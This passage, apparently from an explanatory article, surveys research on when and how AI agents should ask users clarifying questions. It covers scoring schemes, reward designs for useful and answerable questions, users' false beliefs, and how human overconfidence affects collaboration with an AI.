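An agent that asks 20 questions and uncovers all four obstacles scores 0.33, one that asks a single question and uncovers one obstacle scores 0.40, and one that asks four questions and uncovers three obstacles scores 0.75. Many obstacles in these tasks appear only after the agent starts work, so it can't ask about everything in advance.

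The Scale AI researchers describe three ways agents fail. Some are confident in a wrong belief and don't notice the gap in their knowledge. Some notice their uncertainty but make the error anyway, which is a failure of control, not monitoring. Others ask broad questions that don't resolve the problem. When the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to raise its score, it asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in areas outside its training.

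Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that instructions alone made models ask about every request or ask vague questions. They trained a model with two rewards. One depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The other depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, which teaches it what to ask. The model gets a larger reward if the reply raises this probability from 20% to 80% than if it raises it from 20% to 30%, and little reward if the model could have predicted the reply.

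### Knowing what the user knows

A good question must also be one the user can answer. A customer may know which button doesn't work, for example, but not which part of the program controls it. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of the questions agents ask before writing software, found that additional questions often didn't help or even made results worse, because some replies were irrelevant or unusable. The researchers trained a model to choose questions that mattered for the task and that users could answer. It solved about as many tasks as GPT-5 but asked fewer questions, an average of 3.0 compared with 5.1. The users in these tests were simulated, so real people might find different questions hard to answer.

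Users can also be wrong without knowing it. *When and What to Ask* (2026) tests models on requests that leave out important facts and on requests that confidently state something false. A patient might misreport the dose of a medicine, and a model that accepts the wrong dose will base its advice on it. To avoid this, the model has to represent the user's belief separately from the truth, as in the Sally-Anne test, and then decide whether the difference is worth raising.

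People's sense of certainty is an unreliable guide to when they need an AI's help. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* (Richardson and Ball, 2024) reviews evidence that people feel more confident in answers that come to mind quickly and easily. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Someone who feels sure of the wrong answer sees no reason to consult an AI, and may override it when it disagrees.

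Ease of reading might similarly make people too confident in an AI's answers. The effect of long explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues could reflect a general tendency to mistake a good presentation for a good answer, but readers may also have taken length as a sign of knowledge. Richardson and Ball distinguish between monitoring oneself, a partner and the team's performance. A person who checks only whether the AI seems competent may miss that their own corrections make the results worse. They could find out by recording the cases in which they overrode the AI.

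An AI that asks for help needs a similar record of its user. Suppose KnowNo's robot asks for help in 67% of cases, and the user picks the wrong option in 10% of those. Up to 7% of all tasks would then fail for a reason that the guarantee doesn't cover. A better planner would compare its own chance of being right with the user's before asking. If it is 60% confident that the plastic bowl is the right one, it should ask the kitchen's owner, but not a guest who would have to guess between the two bowls.
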